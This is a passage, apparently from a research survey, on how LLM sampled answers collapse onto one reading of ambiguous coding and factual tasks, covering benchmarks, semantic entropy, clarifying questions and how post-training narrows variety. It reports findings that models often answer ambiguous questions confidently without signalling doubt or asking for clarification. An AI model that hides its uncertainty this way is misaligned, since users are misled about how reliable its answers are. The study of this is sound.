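1. Sample a program and record its outputs on the test inputs.
2. Sample another program and compare its outputs with the recorded ones.
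3. If any output differs, stop. The samples have not collapsed.
4. Otherwise, keep sampling until there are $k$ programs. If all of them match, record a collapse.

Stopping early saves money on tasks where the model disagrees with itself, but a collapsed task always takes all $k$ samples. The researchers mostly used ten samples per task at a temperature of 0.8. They counted a collapse as detrimental if none of the programs passed all of the benchmark's tests.

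They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, none of which is among the leading models of late 2026. The tasks were 378 MBPP exercises, 164 somewhat harder Python functions from HumanEval, and 182 competition problems from LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench problems were all published after 1 January 2025, so that the models could not have seen them in training. Each benchmark also had at least one *underspecified* version, with vaguer, less complete or contradictory descriptions, taken from earlier work that Papadakis co-wrote.

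The table gives the share of tasks with detrimental collapse across the three models.

| Benchmark | Original tasks | Underspecified tasks |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | from about 3% | 1.07 to 3.67 times as many |
| MBPP | 10–16% | 23–55% |
| LiveCodeBench | 18–32% | 0.92 to 1.00 times as many |

The 3% for HumanEval is a minimum. On the underspecified version, Qwen3 failed all ten attempts on about 31% of tasks, but its programs disagreed on only about 10%, so at least a fifth of the tasks must have been detrimental collapses. Even if the rate of these collapses had risen by the largest increase in the table, it would have been more than 5% on the original tasks.

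Mu and colleagues' assumption holds on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs disagreed 2.79 times as much on underspecified tasks as on the originals. But on the underspecified versions of MBPP, all ten programs behaved the same way on 50% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model and version.

Dividing the detrimental collapses by all collapses helps show how far to trust a consistent answer. Richter and Papadakis give both numbers for GPT-4.1-mini, and the last column is calculated from them.

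| Version | All ten alike | Alike and wrong | Share of consistent answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 50.3% | 23.0% | 46% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 56.1% | 32.3% | 58% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 57.1% | 49.7% | 87% |
| HumanEval, underspecified | 76.2% | 11.0% | 14% |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 53.3% | 31.9% | 60% |

Agreement was therefore decent evidence of correctness on HumanEval and weaker evidence on the ambiguous MBPP tasks, where 54% of consistent answers were right, compared with 36% of single attempts. On the contradictory tasks, agreement was almost no evidence of correctness, since 13% of consistent answers were right, compared with 11% of single attempts.

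In *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) measured what share of errors is revealed by disagreement between programs. With ten programs per task and 16 models, disagreement revealed about two-thirds of the errors on the original MBPP and HumanEval. The share was much lower for some of the better models. On HumanEval, it was 92% for a small Llama 3 model but only 30% for Claude 4 Opus and 28% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The two Claude models made far fewer errors, but their errors were unusually consistent. This doesn't hold for all capable models, since DeepSeek R1 had a similarly low error rate and disagreement revealed 75% of its errors.

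Valentin and colleagues also say that their method never gives a false alarm. If two programs return different outputs for the same input, at least one must be wrong, so the rate of disagreement can be at most twice the error rate. This follows only if each task has one correct program. If the task is ambiguous, and half the programs sort a list in ascending order and half in descending order, they disagree constantly although each is right for one reading, and the alarm would be false doubt.

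### Why LiveCodeBench hardly changed

In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) created the underspecified versions of HumanEval and LiveCodeBench by deleting one explicit requirement from each description. Across ten models, this lowered the success rate by an average of 11.8 percentage points on HumanEval but only 0.9 on LiveCodeBench.

They attribute the difference to redundancy. A HumanEval task is a short paragraph, whereas a LiveCodeBench problem has a full description, a list of constraints, an input and output format, and several worked examples, so a model can often infer a deleted requirement from the rest of the problem. Some deletions helped because the deleted line had led the model towards the wrong algorithm. Out of about 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, each model solved an average of 29 after the deletions that it had previously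 failed, and failed 39 that it had previously solved.

Many of these deletions probably create no second reading. For example, removing the statement that a road is at most $10^9$ units long doesn't change the problem of finding the shortest route. So the flat result on LiveCodeBench is weak evidence about ambiguity. The high rate of detrimental collapse on the original problems mostly shows that models can fail hard problems consistently.

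That rate also depends on the test inputs. When Richter and Papadakis replaced the benchmark's inputs with 1,000 generated ones, detrimental collapse for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the underspecified LiveCodeBench tasks fell by about half. On most of the other versions it rose by 3% to 14% in relative terms, because the generated inputs were worse at separating wrong programs. For example, lists without decimals cannot separate the two numerical readings of task 294.

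### Could the model have known what was intended?

What counts as "detrimental" depends on the benchmark's tests, which the model does not see. For some of the rewritten MBPP tasks, the intended program is not a reasonable reading of the description, although Richter and Papadakis assume it always is.

Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, made these versions by having GPT-4 rewrite each description to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Five researchers then checked whether each new description sounded natural and had the intended flaw. They judged 85% natural and 93% flawed as intended, and corrected the rest by hand. Neither check shows that the original program is still a reasonable response to the new description.

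| Original task | Rewritten task | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Find the first duplicate in an array | Find the first duplicate, but return the last one | Contradictory |
| Check whether two numbers differ at exactly one bit | Check whether two numbers differ | Incomplete |
| Get the *n* smallest items | Get items from a dataset | Incomplete |
| Find similar elements in two lists | Compare groups and find equal items | Ambiguous |

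A program that returns the last duplicate follows the first rewritten task at least as well as one that returns the first duplicate, but it fails the tests. The second rewritten task is clear. Almost anyone would check whether the numbers are equal, so ten programs that do this are a sensible response. The fourth task still allows the original program, so a failure on it is more informative.

The objection is strongest for contradictory tasks, which produced the highest figure in the 23% to 55% range. I would not use that 55% to estimate how often models misread people. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figure was 23% for the ambiguous versions and 32% for the incomplete ones, and the 32% is probably too high for the same reason.

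The objection weakens the finding that the samples agree less than it might seem to. "Find the first duplicate, but return the last one" is a confused request, and a good assistant would ask about it whatever the tests expect. A tool that asks for clarification only when programs disagree would not ask about the 57% of contradictory tasks where GPT-4.1-mini's programs all behaved alike.

HumanEval offers cleaner evidence because its descriptions usually keep their examples. One underspecified task says to insert a number "into the input list", where the original says to insert it between every two consecutive elements. The example still shows [1, 2, 3] and 4 becoming [1, 4, 2, 4, 3], so the model has enough information to find the intended program. GPT-4.1-mini's detrimental collapses rose from 3% to 11% on this benchmark.

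The rates for the original tasks do not depend on rewriting, but they include ordinary bugs as well as missed readings. Richter and Papadakis identified twelve original MBPP tasks by hand as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. These make up about 3% of the benchmark, while the detrimental collapse rate is 10% to 16%. Their list may well be incomplete, but it gives no reason to think that most of those collapses come from ambiguity. They also do not retest the model with each reading stated explicitly, so the experiment cannot distinguish a collapse of readings from a collapse of answers or a repeated mistake.

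### Simulated conversations

Richter and Papadakis also tested whether clarifying questions would solve the problem. They followed the ClarifyGPT procedure with GPT-4.1-mini and used a second language model, which was given the intended program, to simulate the user. When the sampled programs disagreed, GPT-4.1-mini generated a question, the simulated user answered, and the researchers updated the description and sampled again. They repeated this until all the programs agreed.

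| Version | Solved without questions | Solved after the conversation | Solved with the original description |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2% | 13.8% | 75.8% |
| HumanEval, underspecified | 71.4% | 82.9% | 84.1% |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 25.2% | 26.4% | 28.1% |

Asking questions nearly closed the gap on HumanEval, but most of it remained on MBPP. Detrimental collapse also became more common during the conversations, rising on the ambiguous MBPP tasks from 23.0% before any questions to 37.3% after one round and 48.7% at the end.

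The success rate rose at the same time. The conversation continues until the programs agree, so every task ends in one kind of collapse or the other, and the final 51.3% and 48.7% add up to 100%. The questions corrected many wrong answers, but they also replaced visible doubt about the remaining wrong answers with false confidence.

At the start, GPT-4.1-mini's programs agreed and were right on 27.3% of the ambiguous tasks, and agreed but were wrong on 23.0%. The model asked no questions about these tasks. It did ask about the other 49.7%, which raised its success rate on them from about 18% to 48%. By a rough calculation, slightly less than half of the tasks it still got wrong at the end were ones it had never asked about.

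Those later failures arise partly because the model's questions can cover only differences between programs it has already written. Suppose that, on task 294, every program counts decimals as candidates for the maximum, but some return nothing for a list without numbers while others raise an error. The model's question will be about lists without numbers. After the user answers truthfully, the programs agree, but they all still return 7.5 instead of 3. None of the sampled programs considered only whole numbers, so comparing them could not have led to the right question.

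A real user might notice the misunderstanding and mention it without being asked, or might give worse answers than a simulated user who knows the solution. The conversations cannot show which effect is larger. Neither effect would change the results for tasks where the model never asks a question.

### How many samples would be enough?

Ten samples may simply be too few to reveal a reading that the model adopts only occasionally. Richter and Papadakis adapt a result from Valentin and colleagues to calculate how many one would need. Let $\epsilon$ be the smallest probability of different behaviour that we want to detect. If the model behaves differently with probability $\epsilon$ or more, each sample misses this with probability at most $1-\epsilon$, and $k$ independent samples all miss it with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^k$. To keep that risk at or below $\delta$, we need

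$$(1-\epsilon)^k \leq \delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad k \geq \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\epsilon)}$$

The inequality changes direction in the last step because $\log(1-\epsilon)$ is negative. For a 1% probability of different behaviour and 95% confidence, $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and $\delta$ is 0.05, so

$$k \geq \frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.99} = \frac{-2.996}{-0.01005} \approx 298.1$$

That rounds up to 299 comparisons. The first program only provides the behaviour to compare against, so strictly one needs 300 samples.

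By the same formula, ten identical programs rule out, at 95% confidence, only alternatives that the model would produce at least 26% of the time. Twenty-five identical programs lower that threshold to 11%. Running all 378 MBPP tasks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost about \$13 with ten samples per task, and the researchers estimate that 300 samples per task would cost over \$391.

More samples helped in the experiments. On the original MBPP tasks, GPT-4.1-mini's detrimental collapse rate fell from 19.6% with five samples to 11.1% with ten and 8.5% with 25. On HumanEval, it was 3.0% with both ten and 25. Raising the temperature also helped a little and required no extra computation. With ten samples, the rate on MBPP fell from 15.1% at temperature 0.2 to 10.3% at 1.0.

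But the bound concerns only what the model would write in further samples. If a model never adopts the whole-number reading of task 294, it could write 300 identical programs that are all wrong, and the bound would still be correct that a different program is unlikely to appear.

Statisticians have another way to allow for things that a small sample has missed. Ecologists use it to estimate how many species live in an area when they have caught only some of them, and McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, apply it to the meanings of a model's answers. If $k$ samples contain $m$ different meanings, and $f_1$ of those meanings appear only once, the Good–Turing estimate of the total number of meanings is

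$$\hat{N} = \frac{mk}{k - f_1}$$

If many meanings appear only once in the samples, this suggests that others remain unseen. Ten samples split 9/1 between two meanings give an estimate of 2.2 meanings in total, and a 7/1/1/1 split gives 5.7.

McCabe and colleagues found that ordinary semantic entropy with ten samples usually underestimates its value at 100 samples. To correct this, they estimated the number of meanings by combining the Good–Turing estimate with one based on how strongly the answers entail each other. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the correction reduced the mean squared error for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from 1.79 to 0.69. The estimated number of meanings was also better than semantic entropy for detecting wrong answers.

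This estimate is useful only when the sample contains some disagreement. Ten identical answers have $m = 1$ and $f_1 = 0$, so the estimate is exactly 1 and the estimated probability of an unseen meaning is zero. The sample-size bound is more cautious and allows that probability to be as high as 26%.

### A similar pattern with images

The closest comparison outside programming is with models that answer questions about pictures. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a misleading picture of a bag. The model calls it a "pouch" in every sample, so semantic entropy is low. When they add slight random noise to the picture, the answers vary between "pouch", "bag" and "pocket".

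To find out when this happens, they took pictures that the model Qwen2.5-VL had got wrong in VILP, a benchmark whose questions suggest an answer that the picture contradicts. They estimated the model's certainty about the visual content by converting its internal representation of each part of the picture into probabilities over words, then compared the most and least certain fifths of cases. Semantic entropy was high only in the least certain fifth. In the most certain fifth, the model gave nearly the same wrong answer every time, until noise in the picture made its answers more varied.

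Their own score samples one answer from each of ten noisy copies and accounts for how much the answers differ in meaning. On VILP, it raised the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5-VL's errors from 0.535, barely better than guessing, to 0.650. On a second benchmark of misleading pictures, the AUROC rose from 0.728 to 0.826. Not all of the gain comes from the noise, but adding noise to standard semantic entropy raised its AUROC from 0.702 to 0.761 on a set of more ordinary pictures.

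The parallel with ambiguous tasks is only partial. Each picture has one correct answer, so a model that answers wrongly has misjudged the evidence rather than overlooked a legitimate second reading. Ta and colleagues also measure how well a score ranks errors, which gives no rate to compare with the 10% to 16% for MBPP. The improvement was uneven. With Gemma 3 on VILP, the new method scored only 0.665, compared with 0.660 for standard semantic entropy.

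## Why do models settle on one reading or one answer?

In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, which produces a base model. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and continues with methods that reward some answers over others. A model's answers seem to narrow mostly during post-training.

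### Base models are often well calibrated

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, apply this idea to sampled answers. They take the agreement score, the share of samples that give the most common answer, as the model's confidence. The model is *semantically calibrated* if, for every share $c$,

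$$P(\text{top answer is correct} \mid \text{its share is } c) = c$$

Pretraining rewards the prediction of tokens, not meanings, so it is surprising that this should hold at all. The explanation is that a miscalibrated model could easily reduce its loss. Suppose that a model gives its top answer 70% of the time on a set of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The part of the loss that depends on the split between the top answer and all others is

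$$-(0.6 \ln 0.7 + 0.4 \ln 0.3) = 0.696$$

If the model made every wording of its top answer less likely, so that the answer's total probability fell to 60%, its average loss would drop to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume, with only partial theoretical support, that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy to learn.

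The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict how its answers will be distributed before it writes the first word. It can't correct for answering "Paris" too often without some internal estimate of how often it will give that answer. We would therefore expect base models to be calibrated when they answer directly. They may not be when they write out their reasoning first (*chain-of-thought*), because the answer then depends on reasoning they have not yet done.

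In more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the small ones. The evaluations used 50 samples per question and models of up to 72 billion parameters. Instruct models were often miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. With chain-of-thought, base models were *under*confident in mathematics. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead over the others.

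The researchers also compared three versions of the same Mistral model. The base version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that also went through *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the one people preferred more likely relative to the other.

Calibration is an average over many questions, though, so even a calibrated model can be overconfident on ambiguous ones. Suppose a model gives its top answer 90% of the time on each of 100 questions. That answer is right on all 80 of the clear questions, but it is what the user meant on only 10 of the 20 ambiguous ones. Its top answer is therefore right on 90 of the 100 questions, which makes the model perfectly calibrated overall, even though it is 90% confident on the ambiguous questions and right on only half of them.

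### Rewards favour the commonest reading

Suppose that 60% of people who ask who voiced the snake mean the 2016 film, and let $q$ be the probability that a model answers "Johansson". Under the loss used in pretraining, the best value of $q$ is 0.6. Now suppose that training instead gives a reward of 1 whenever the model names the actor the user had in mind. The expected reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

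This is highest at $q = 1$, so the model does best by always answering "Johansson", although 40% of users then get the wrong actor.

Many training methods limit this effect with a penalty for moving away from the base model. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, give the usual objective, which is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the base model's probability of answer $y$ and $r(y)$ is its expected reward, the best solution is

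$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If the base model answers "Johansson" 60% of the time, the trained model would give that answer 92% of the time with $\beta$ at 0.1, and 99% of the time with $\beta$ at 0.05. The penalty therefore prevents the other reading from disappearing entirely, but can leave it too rare to appear in ten samples.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) gives direct evidence that post-training narrows a model's answers, though the effect varies a lot between models. Liu measured the share of TruthfulQA questions on which every sampled answer fell into one group. This share was 1.0% for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the instruct version. In a series of models based on Mistral, it rose from 0% for the base model to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. But it was only 0.5% for Tulu 3, whose training also included DPO, so the effect depends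 on the details of training.

The share of questions whose answers all fall into a single group depends heavily on how one groups the answers. In the largest experiment, the share was 40% with Liu's main method, which compares the word pairs that two answers share, and 79% with a method based on similarity of meaning. Since the main method is sensitive to wording, some of the gap between the base and instruct versions of Qwen could come from more uniform phrasing. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.5 did not remove the effect, as the share was still 38%.

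*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested whether the chat format, rather than the training, causes the miscalibration. It compared base and instruct versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and measured confidence from the probabilities of the four options. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the instruct models without the chat format and 0.22 with it, so training accounts for most of the miscalibration.

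The instruct models were still worse calibrated when the researchers asked the models how confident they were. They were also more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked.

These results explain why Tomov and colleagues found near-zero entropy in instruct models even on questions with several valid answers. But MMLU questions have one correct option each, and Liu did not separate questions by reading, so neither experiment shows that a second reading was present in the base model and then disappeared.

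### Training on one solution

Supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model on one example answer per question. Khan and colleagues point out that this does nothing to preserve other valid answers. They trained a small Qwen model on MATH, a set of competition problems, and compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several of the model's answers relative to each other.

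| Training | Accuracy, one attempt | Solved within 100 attempts | Entropy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.1% | 62.0% | 2.45 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.4% | 66.0% | 0.85 |
| GRPO | 63.5% | 73.9% | 1.35 |

Each of these problems has one correct final answer, and a better model should make fewer different mistakes, so the fall in entropy from the base model is not a fault in itself. The comparison between the two trained models is more informative. They were about equally accurate on a single attempt, but the one with supervised fine-tuning gave less varied answers and solved fewer problems when it had 100 attempts.

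This seems to conflict with the Mistral results, where supervised fine-tuning did little harm, but the amount of training may explain the difference. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the loss on new problems was lowest after 1,000 steps and had more than doubled by step 5,000, while the loss on the training problems kept falling. The argument for calibration depends on training stopping before the model overfits in this way.

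GRPO and similar methods often use *verifiable rewards*, where a program checks each answer and gives every correct one the same reward. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) studied how training with these rewards affects the variety of a model's solutions. They used ModeBench, a benchmark of problems with many correct solutions. Its checking program also records which solution the model found, so nobody has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

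In one task, a model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, answered each of 128 such problems eight times. All 1,024 answers were correct, but the model produced an average of only 1.16 distinct colourings per problem. Two answers to the same problem were identical 95.1% of the time. If the model had chosen evenly among the possible colourings, they would have been identical about 19% of the time.

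More sampling helped little. With 512 attempts on each of 32 such problems, the model found 1.72 colourings on average. On the hardest programming problems in the test, it found 1.34 of about 355 solutions on average. The other six commercial models in the study also gave a narrow range of solutions, partly because of the prompts. When the researchers removed hints from the algebra problems, GPT-5.6 Sol found almost 0.9 more solutions per problem in eight correct answers.

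The researchers could not compare these commercial models with versions from before reinforcement learning, so they trained smaller models themselves. With a Qwen model of 3 billion parameters, variety among correct answers fell in 14 of 15 comparisons. The model solved 73 of 128 programming problems in more than one way before training, but as few as 22 after one of the training methods.

### Why equal rewards still produce a winner

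A reward that treats all correct solutions alike might be expected to preserve their proportions. d'Aliberti and colleagues explain why it doesn't, using a simplified model in which each solution $c$ has its own score $z_c$ and a probability $\pi_c$ that depends on the scores. If $P$ is the total probability of a correct answer, training increases the score of a correct solution in proportion to

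$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial z_c} = \pi_c (1 - P)$$

Suppose two correct solutions have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and wrong answers make up the rest. The first gets a push of 0.15 and the second a push of 0.10, so the gap between them grows. In the simplified model, the leading solution eventually has all the probability.

Rare solutions also stop appearing in training, so they cannot earn a reward. The researchers sampled 16 answers per problem at each step. A solution with a probability of 1% appears in about 15% of groups of 16, and one with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than 2%.

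ModeBench is only indirect evidence about readings, because its problems are all unambiguous and a user who wants a valid colouring is satisfied with any valid one. The same process could affect readings if training rewarded the correct answer to any reading of a question. The model would then tend to settle on whichever name it favoured at first, Johansson or Holloway, even if users meant each film equally often. If the reward accepted only Johansson, the pressure to settle on one name would be stronger still. None of these experiments tested this by training a model on ambiguous questions.

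### Do models notice the ambiguity?

A model might also recognise that a question is ambiguous and answer it anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested this with 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. They used ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all well behind the current ones. They asked each model whether a question was ambiguous. Separately, they asked it to answer the question, and another model recorded whether the response contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

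The table shows results for five of the models when they answered without supporting passages from Wikipedia. The last column is the share of ambiguous questions on which the model asked for clarification.

| Model | Ambiguous questions recognised | Clear questions recognised | Asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 38.1% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 94.1% | 0.5% |
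| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 69.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 38.4% | 4.9% |

Su and Cardie conclude that models often know a question is ambiguous but don't show it. The table clearly supports the second claim, but the evidence that models know is weaker. GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 62% of the clear ones. Averaging each model's success rates on the two kinds of question gives scores between 51% and 62% for the ten models, where guessing would give 50%. AmbigQA's labels may have missed some real ambiguity, but GPT-4o also called 65% of the questions that annotators had rewritten to specify one reading ambiguous.

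The low rate of clarifying questions is also partly a result of the set-up, because the researchers asked the models to answer directly, which discourages them from replying with a question. The researchers' categories also do not distinguish an answer that covers both films from one that covers a single film without mentioning the other.

Still, how often the models asked for clarification had little to do with whether the question was ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked slightly more often on clear questions (5.4%) than on ambiguous ones (4.9%). When given supporting passages, all the models answered ambiguous questions more accurately, but none asked for clarification more often, and most asked less often.

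Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards models for answers that people find helpful, which teaches them to hide their doubts. This is plausible but untested, since they did not compare models before and after training. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, review earlier research in which models were only a third as likely as people to seek clarification. They classify this failure to ask, along with overconfidence and the loss of variety, as miscalibration. But they intend their framework to diagnose failures, not to explain their causes, so grouping the three together is not evidence that one change in training would fix them all.

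### Collapse of readings or collapse of answers?

Reward-based training should mainly cause a collapse of readings. It makes the less common answer rarer when the question is vague, but the model can still know that answer and give it when someone names the 1967 film. This fits Su and Cardie's results, in which GPT-4.1 correctly answered every rewritten version of 21% of the ambiguous questions. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain why it so rarely asked which version the user meant.

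For its answers to collapse, a model must also give the same answer even after the user has stated which reading they mean. The closest evidence comes from *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025), which studied how well models adjust to information in the prompt. In one task, a model is given a person's answers to some survey questions and has to predict that person's other answers.

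Instruction tuning significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons between base and instruct models and improved it in only 7. On ordinary tests of ability, where the examples in the prompt mainly show what the task is, it reduced accuracy in only 2 of 24. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may give models strong priors that the prompt fails to override. That could make models settle on one answer, but the evidence is weak because following the words "in the 1967 film" is much easier than inferring a stranger's opinions from a few examples.

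Su and Cardie's rewritten questions could provide a more direct test. GPT-4.1 got about 45% of them wrong. If its wrong answer for one reading was usually the correct answer for another, that would indicate that it was settling on one answer for different readings. But Su and Cardie report only how often the models were right, so the errors could equally come from gaps in knowledge.

### Training models to keep their variety

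As a remedy, Sorensen and colleagues propose Spectrum Tuning, which trains the model on many valid outputs for each task instead of one. They collected more than 90 tasks, including opinion surveys, poems and draws from random distributions. Each training example has a description of the task followed by several outputs in random order, and the loss covers only the outputs. When the model predicts the first output, it has little besides the description to go on, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the plausible outputs. It can then use the earlier outputs to narrow down the later ones.

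Three base models were trained this way and tested on tasks from sources outside the training data. In 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons, the new models had a lower loss than the base models, and they were the best calibrated in 9 of 15. Accuracy mostly stayed the same. The method aims for a wide spread before the user clarifies and a quick adjustment afterwards, both of which ambiguous questions require. However, the tasks did not include questions with several readings.

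Khan and colleagues keep more variety by saving ten versions of a model during ordinary fine-tuning, then training a fresh copy mostly on answers from those versions. On MATH, this raised the entropy of the answers from 0.85 to 1.28 and the share of problems solved within 100 attempts from 66% to 74%. The method needs no reward, but it doesn't filter out wrong answers. It also cannot add a reading that none of the saved versions produced.

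d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each correct solution that the model finds during reinforcement learning, and keep training on all the stored solutions equally. A rare solution then no longer has to reappear by chance. With a small Qwen model, the chance that two correct answers differed rose from 0.004 to 0.376, and the share of problems solved within eight attempts rose from 44% to 75%. To use this for readings, one would need a program that could tell which reading an answer addressed, which is much harder than comparing two colourings.

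### The risk in rewarding agreement

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, take nearly the opposite approach. They want agreement between samples to be a reliable sign of correctness, so they reward correct answers for agreeing with the other samples and wrong answers for disagreeing with them. Let $Q_j$ be 1 if answer $j$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\hat p_j$ be the share of the other samples that agree with it. The reward is

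$$r_j = Q_j + \lambda\left[\,Q_j \hat p_j + (1-Q_j)(1-\hat p_j)\,\right]$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. The gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over four sets of short factual questions, fell from 0.17 to 0.11 for a Llama model and from 0.26 to 0.11 for a Qwen model. The method also made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is an improvement for questions with one correct answer, because a model that repeats the same mistake no longer looks as confident as one that is right.

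On an ambiguous question, the same reward would encourage the model to settle on one answer. Suppose five of eight samples name Johansson and three name Holloway. Each Johansson answer agrees with four of the other seven samples, and each Holloway answer with two. With $\lambda$ at 1.2, the rewards are as follows.

| Answer | Reward if both names count as correct | Reward if only Johansson counts |
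|---|---|---|
| Johansson | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Holloway | 1.34 | 0.86 |

Yu and colleagues use GRPO, which makes answers more likely if they score above their group's average and less likely if they score below it. Holloway loses probability in both cases. If both names count as correct and the reward is for correctness alone, every sample scores 1, so this group gives the model no reason to change. The reward for agreement creates a pressure towards one film, and this pressure is strongest late in training because the reward's weight rises.

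Yu and colleagues prove that when nearly all of a model's answers are correct, the agreement part of the reward is highest if the answers are all the same. They give this as a reason to combine the agreement reward with a reward for correctness. That combination is enough when a question has one correct answer. They also allow a question to have a set of acceptable answers, but do not discuss what happens if those answers belong to different readings.

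Their measure of calibration would not reveal the problem either. It converts semantic entropy into a confidence of $e^{-SE}$. This is 0.5 when the samples are split evenly between the two actors and 1 when all the samples are Johansson. If both names count as correct, accuracy is 100% in both cases, so the model appears better calibrated once it stops mentioning Holloway.

This may already affect some of the published results. One of the four test sets, NQ-Open, comes from Natural Questions, which is also the source of AmbigQA's questions. According to Su and Cardie, AmbigQA found more than half of the questions in that collection underspecified. Yu and colleagues do not report results for ambiguous questions separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement on NQ-Open came from dropping valid readings. Comparing each answer only with others about the same film would remove the penalty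 for Holloway, but training would then require identifying which film each answer was about.

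## When is disagreement mistaken for error, and can the score be corrected?

Suppose that a question has $N$ equally good answers, and that a model knows them all and favours none. It gives each answer a probability of $1/N$. If we take the negative logarithm of an answer's probability as its uncertainty score, every answer gets

$$-\log \frac{1}{N} = \log N$$

Suppose a question has $N$ valid answers and the model gives each one probability $1/N$. Semantic entropy is the average of $-\log p$ over the answers, so it equals $\log N$. The score is 0 for one valid answer, 0.69 for two, 1.39 for four and 2.30 for ten. The model makes no errors in any of these cases, but it looks more doubtful as the number of valid answers grows.

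Goloburda and colleagues derive this result for sequence probability and note that related scores have the same problem because they also depend only on the model's distribution over answers.

Subtracting $\log N$, where $N$ is the number of valid answers, would bring the perfect model's score back to zero, but it requires knowing $N$ for each question. Even with $N$ known, the subtraction can't distinguish valid answers from wrong ones. If two names are valid and a model alternates between two other names, its entropy is also 0.69, so its corrected score is also zero. A correction has to use some information about which answers are valid, or at least about what kind of question it is.

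The formula also assumes that the model spreads its answers evenly. Instruct models often settle on one answer even when several are valid, so they may show less false doubt than $\log N$ suggests.

### The same topic, asked three ways

To test how much this matters in practice, Goloburda and colleagues built 539 matched sets of three questions. They took questions with several valid answers from the MAQA dataset and had GPT-5 rewrite each one in three ways. The first version has only one correct answer, chosen from the list, which isolates missing knowledge. The second asks for any one item from the list, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third removes a key detail from the single-answer version. In an example from the instructions to GPT-5, a question about the first football club to win three named European cups becomes a question about "all three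 of those tournaments".

Graduate students checked every question and searched the web to confirm the single answers. The ambiguous versions were the hardest to write. Of 592 candidates, the students accepted 348 unchanged, edited 218 and rejected 26.

The researchers used the instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, and scored about 20 uncertainty measures by the *prediction rejection ratio*. To compute it, they discarded each model's answers, most uncertain first, and tracked the accuracy of those that remained. The ratio is the improvement over discarding at random, divided by the improvement a perfect ranking would give, so random discarding scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

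The table shows which family the best-performing measure belonged to in each setting. "Hybrid" measures combine token probabilities with agreement between samples, and the researchers count semantic entropy among them.

| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Hybrid, 0.74 | Hybrid, 0.62 | Hybrid, 0.58 |
| Several valid answers | Token probabilities, 0.64 | Hybrid, 0.50 | Token probabilities, 0.57 |
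| One correct answer, mixed with missing details | Hybrid, 0.66 | Agreement, 0.53 | Stated confidence, 0.56 |
| All three kinds mixed | Agreement, 0.55 | Agreement, 0.56 | Agreement, 0.50 |

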